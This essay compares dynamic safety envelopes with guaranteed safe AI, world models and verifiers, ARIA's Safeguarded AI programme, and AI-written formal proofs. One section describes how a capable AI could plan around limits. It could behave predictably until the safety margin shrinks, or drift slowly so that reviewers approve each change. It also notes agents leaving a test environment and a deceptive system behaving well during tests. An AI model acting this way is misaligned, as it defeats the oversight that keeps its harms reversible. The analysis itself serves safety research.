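Manheim and Homewood therefore expect operators to argue that their methods are sufficient for each risk, and to document the conditions under which each method works, how it can fail and when they will review it. For a dynamic envelope, operators would have to compare the time before harm becomes irreversible with the time people need to detect a change, understand it and respond. If people take too long, the automatic limits have to keep the harm reversible until people can respond. Manheim's 2018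 paper doesn't make this comparison.

### Systems that can plan around a limit

None of these experiments shows that a limit would hold against a system trying to defeat it. Cheng and colleagues tested agents that made mistakes or were misled by an attacker, not agents working against their own safeguards. The shield for robots assumes that its model's recent errors are a good guide to the next one. A system that understood this could behave predictably until the safety margin had shrunk, and then do something the model predicts badly.

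A capable system could also influence the people who revise the envelope. If it knew what they looked at, it could change its behaviour slowly enough for each revision to seem reasonable, as the patient attacker does with the weekly average. Slow review would then help the system, because it would have weeks to prepare for each decision.

Manheim did not intend his scheme for such systems, and the separation he relies on may not hold for them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents left the environment where the company was testing them. METR, an independent evaluator, examined the incident in a report that August.

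Manheim and Homewood think it is far from clear that anyone can ever robustly control the most advanced AI systems. They note that some researchers think this is fundamentally impossible, and that many experts believe it may require major changes in how developers design these systems. They also cite an argument by Mitchell and colleagues that nobody should build fully autonomous general systems. Anyone who can retrain a language model may also be able to remove its safety training, which Manheim and Homewood count as circumventing a control. A separate envelope avoids this weakness only while the envelope's operator is the one running the model, because someone with their own copy can leave the envelope out.

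## Guaranteed safe AI: limits backed by proof

Manheim proposed his envelope for domains where nobody has a good model of safe behaviour, but other researchers want to build such a model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI in safety-critical uses should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants, and that developers should have to supply evidence that it does. The paper's 17 authors, who include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, call their family of approaches guaranteed safe AI.

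### What the guarantee consists of

The approach has three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it will not.

For a delivery drone, the world model would cover wind, batteries and people on the ground. The specification might allow at most one injury in ten million flights, and the verifier would check whether the drone's control program stays within that limit.

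The world model can give a range of probabilities for each situation and action instead of an exact prediction, which helps when nobody knows the exact odds. Suppose the chance that the car ahead brakes hard during a trip is somewhere between 1 and 5 per cent, and one hard stop in 1,000 ends in a crash. The verifier has to use the 5 per cent figure, so it bounds the risk at 5 crashes in 100,000 trips.

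### Why testing is not enough

To check AI systems, developers mostly test them and fix the failures they find. Dalrymple and colleagues object that testers can miss serious failures. OpenAI had ChatGPT tested for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. An attacker may also search harder than the testers did, and a deceptive system could recognise a test and behave well until the test ends.

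Even a test record without failures supports only a limited conclusion. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that drives a million miles without needing its test driver. This suggests a failure rate below one in a million miles, but only weakly, because a car with exactly that rate has a 37 per cent chance of completing the distance without a failure. Ruling out that rate with 95 per cent confidence takes about three million miles without a failure. The result also holds only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to autonomous cars.

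The paper compares AI with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better theory later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. But bridges are an easier case, because steel does not change its behaviour in response to the engineer's calculations.

### A self-driving car with a backup

Self-driving cars are one of the paper's worked examples. The specification is a "rulebook", a set of rules ranked by priority, so avoiding a pedestrian could outrank staying in lane. The world model covers the car's parts, other road users, the road layout and the weather. Experts write some of it and the rest comes from data. Neural networks can still do the driving.

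While the car is moving, monitors check whether the world model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over, which uses a smaller set of core safety rules and assumes less about the surroundings. For example, the main system's proof might apply only on dry roads. When the monitors detect ice, the backup could slow the car and leave a gap that is safe on ice.

Such a backup would fill the gap that Manheim left for systems that can't simply stop.

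### How the two proposals compare

| | Dynamic safety envelope | Guaranteed safe AI |
|---|---|---|
| Policy system | Can be opaque | Can be opaque |
| Limits | In a separate safety system | In a specification that a verifier applies |
| Outside control | A regulator or consortium can set the limits | The public should ideally help set them, and regulators can audit them |
| Sign of trouble | New data differ from past data | Observations contradict the world model |
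| Automatic response | Stop, or stop learning from the suspect data | Switch to a backup system |
| Assurance | Somewhat safer, with no guarantee | A proof or a bound on the risk, relative to the world model |

A fixed world model also helps against slow attacks. Like the fixed reference average in the account-banning example, it would reveal a gradual change, unless somebody kept refitting the model to recent data.

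The largest difference is the assurance. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models, specifications and verifiers by how much safety each would give if it worked. They don't rate Manheim's proposal, so the last column here is an inference from their definitions:

| Scale | Lowest level | Highest level | Manheim's account-banning example |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none | 5: none needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds | 0: the detector knows only what past data looked like |
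| Specification | 0: none | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts | 3 for the hand-written rules, 1 where reviewers rely on judgment |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 10: a guarantee with a proof short enough for people to check | 0, or 1 if the operator runs some tests |

Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier at level 8 or above for a strong guarantee. The RSS rule for following distance would qualify, since it has a proof.

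The similarity between the two proposals is not evidence of influence. The 2024 paper cites Manheim's work with Scott Garrabrant on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people make it a target, but it cites neither his 2018 paper nor RSS. Manheim has since taken an interest in the newer approach. He and Homewood describe it as work towards reliable world models that could replace "ad-hoc application-specific limitations". The rule that protects certain accounts from automatic suspension is one such limitation.

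### How long a guarantee lasts

A proof about a world model is only as good as the model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound for a system that provably meets its specification in the model:

P ≥ (1 − ε)^n

where

- P is the probability that the system meets the specification in the real world for the whole period;
- ε is the highest chance, at any step, that the world model is wrong;
- n is the number of steps.

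If the model has a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong in any hour, the guarantee weakens quickly:

| Period | Hours | Lowest probability that the system stays safe |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 24 | 0.98 |
| One week | 168 | 0.85 |
| 30 days | 720 | 0.49 |
| One year | 8,760 | 0.0002 |

These are lower limits, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. Still, they explain why the authors suggest approving a system for a short period, then shutting it down or moving it to a safe mode unless it passes another check. Daily checks don't change the chance that the model will fail at some point in the month, but if a check catches the failure, the system relies on a wrong model for at most a day instead of weeks. A shorter period is also easier to verify.

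No proof supplies the value of ε. To keep the bound at 0.99 for 30 days, ε would have to be about one in 72,000 per hour. Showing this by observation with 95 per cent confidence would take around 215,000 hours without an error in the model. A fleet of 1,000 cars could collect those hours in nine days, but the evidence would cover only the roads and weather the cars encountered. Testing is therefore still needed, but now to check the model.

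A backup controller can shorten the period that a safety proof must cover. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), by one of the 2024 paper's authors, describes a design with an advanced controller and a simpler, more cautious one. The verifier only has to check about two steps ahead that the cautious controller could still recover, rather than prove that the advanced controller is always safe. If the check fails, the cautious controller takes over at once. RSS works similarly, since it doesn't restrict how a car drives while the car still has room to brake.

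### Provable safety, given the assumptions

A post on the forum LessWrong in September 2024, probably by Manheim himself, applied this reasoning to cars. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* builds the case in layers:

1. The car's software runs on a small core that engineers have proved free of certain bugs.
2. Engineers measure how often the sensors fail, and add spare ones.
3. RSS defines what the car must do to avoid causing a crash.
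4. Simple, provable code blocks any action by the driving AI that would break those rules.

The last layer is a safety envelope, and the driving AI behind it can remain opaque and unsafe. The author claims only that proof can be useful in a physical system among unpredictable people.

The sensor layer is harder to get right than it looks because sensors can fail together. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss one car in 10,000, and their failures are independent, both will miss the same car once in 100 million times. But fog can blind both, and if only 1 per cent of each sensor's failures have a shared cause, the combined rate rises to about one in a million, a hundred times higher.

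In the comments on the post, one reader called RSS an extremely simplified "toy world" and pointed out that the post had claimed rule-following cars would "have" accidents only if their sensors were wrong. The author changed "have" to "cause". Another reader doubted that simple code could block every unsafe action and still let the car drive well. The author replied that the code would mostly need to limit speed for a car staying in its lane. Mobileye's commercial use of RSS suggests that such limits can leave a car usable, although a person still watches the road in the cars already on sale.

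The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich argued that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because a system would need to know exactly how much it does not know. Pedestrians, deer and new kinds of scooter may behave in ways the designers did not foresee. The author agreed with this as a general claim, but did not accept it as an objection to the narrower claim under discussion. The discussion produced a more accurate name, "provable safety modulo assumptions", which the author added to the title. Researchers could then measure progress by how far they reduce the assumptions.

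### Has the problem only moved?

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, argued in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that guaranteed safe AI only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. He also considers the internal numbers of a large AI model far too complex to verify formally.

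Another critic, Andrew Dickson, uses the Perseverance Mars mission as an example. Ammann quotes his point that engineers proved properties of the lander's onboard software but nothing about the physical landing, so a faulty transistor could still have ended the mission.

Ammann accepts that the guarantees concern a model, but replies that the model can be cautious instead of exact. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is correct whether the true figure is 20 or 45, and that may be enough for the proof. Similarly, to rule out infection by a virus, researchers could check whether any of its proteins can get it into a human cell, without simulating a whole human body. Because it is cautious, this test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

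She answers the objection about the complexity of AI models by saying that the proofs would cover the world model and the system's outputs, not the AI's internal workings. Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, but guaranteed safe AI at least makes them explicit, so other people can challenge them.

Hatfield-Dodds was not persuaded, and in a comment on her reply he called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a working demonstration. He also complained that its supporters cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that it is feasible, but the dangers of advanced AI in general to argue that it is important. He thought run-time monitoring was an excellent idea, but pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. That last objection is too strong, because when a guarantee depends on assumptions, there is good reason to monitor them.

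His complaint about scope is harder to answer. Ammann herself thinks the approach suits electricity grids and supply chains better than chatbots, because language is too open to specify safety formally. She also excludes problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their behaviour averages out over large numbers. Manheim's account-banning classifier has both difficulties, because it judges language and a single attacker can decide what it learns. Guaranteed safe AI is therefore least useful in the kind of domain he designed his envelope for.

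### A British programme changes course

The largest test of these ideas is a £59 million programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency runs and describes in *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple designed the programme and was its first director. He wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy while a "gatekeeper" checked its outputs against a specification. He hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through such gatekeepers.

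In November 2025 the agency dropped its plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have most of the necessary skills. The agency moved the £18 million to tools for writing models, specifications and proofs.

It later cancelled a planned funding round for physical applications and made cybersecurity the priority. It said rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. Like Manheim's envelope, a gatekeeper doesn't protect anyone from a person who runs a powerful model without one.

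Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as director. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), she judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, and aims instead to make society more resilient. She also writes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Here she concedes much of the critics' argument about where the difficulty lies. The programme responds by building tools that help people find hidden assumptions and cases the specification missed.

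Building the models still takes a lot of human work. One team in the programme interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry to model its supply chains, a domain that Ammann considers well suited to the approach.

### What cheaper proofs change

Progress on the verifier has been much faster. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make formal verification mainstream, partly because mistakes in AI-written proofs do little harm. A small, trusted program checks each proof and rejects invalid ones, so the AI can try again.

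Events soon supported him. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how its AI model Claude, working largely on its own, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

In October 2026 Anthropic applied the same ability to ordinary software in a project with the company Theorem. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) presents Claude's proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had escaped detection for years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the scale of the work in its title. Earlier projects needed far more human labour. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system core, took 20 person-years.

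The new proofs are also limited to 239 test programs, inputs under 64 megabytes and a model of one type of chip and operating system, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Within those limits, the programs will finish without crashing, misusing memory or failing a built-in check. They could still return a wrong answer that no check covers.

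The project succeeded where the specification was easy to write and the world being modeled was a computer, which people designed and can describe exactly. Making proofs easier to produce will help much less with icy roads or political propaganda, where the model and the specification are the hard parts.

Proofs could strengthen a dynamic safety envelope. A social network could prove that its classifier cannot alter the envelope's code, and that the software never suspends a protected account without a person's approval. These proofs cover only the software's behavior, so the network would still need people to find out whether a suspended account belonged to a bot or an activist.
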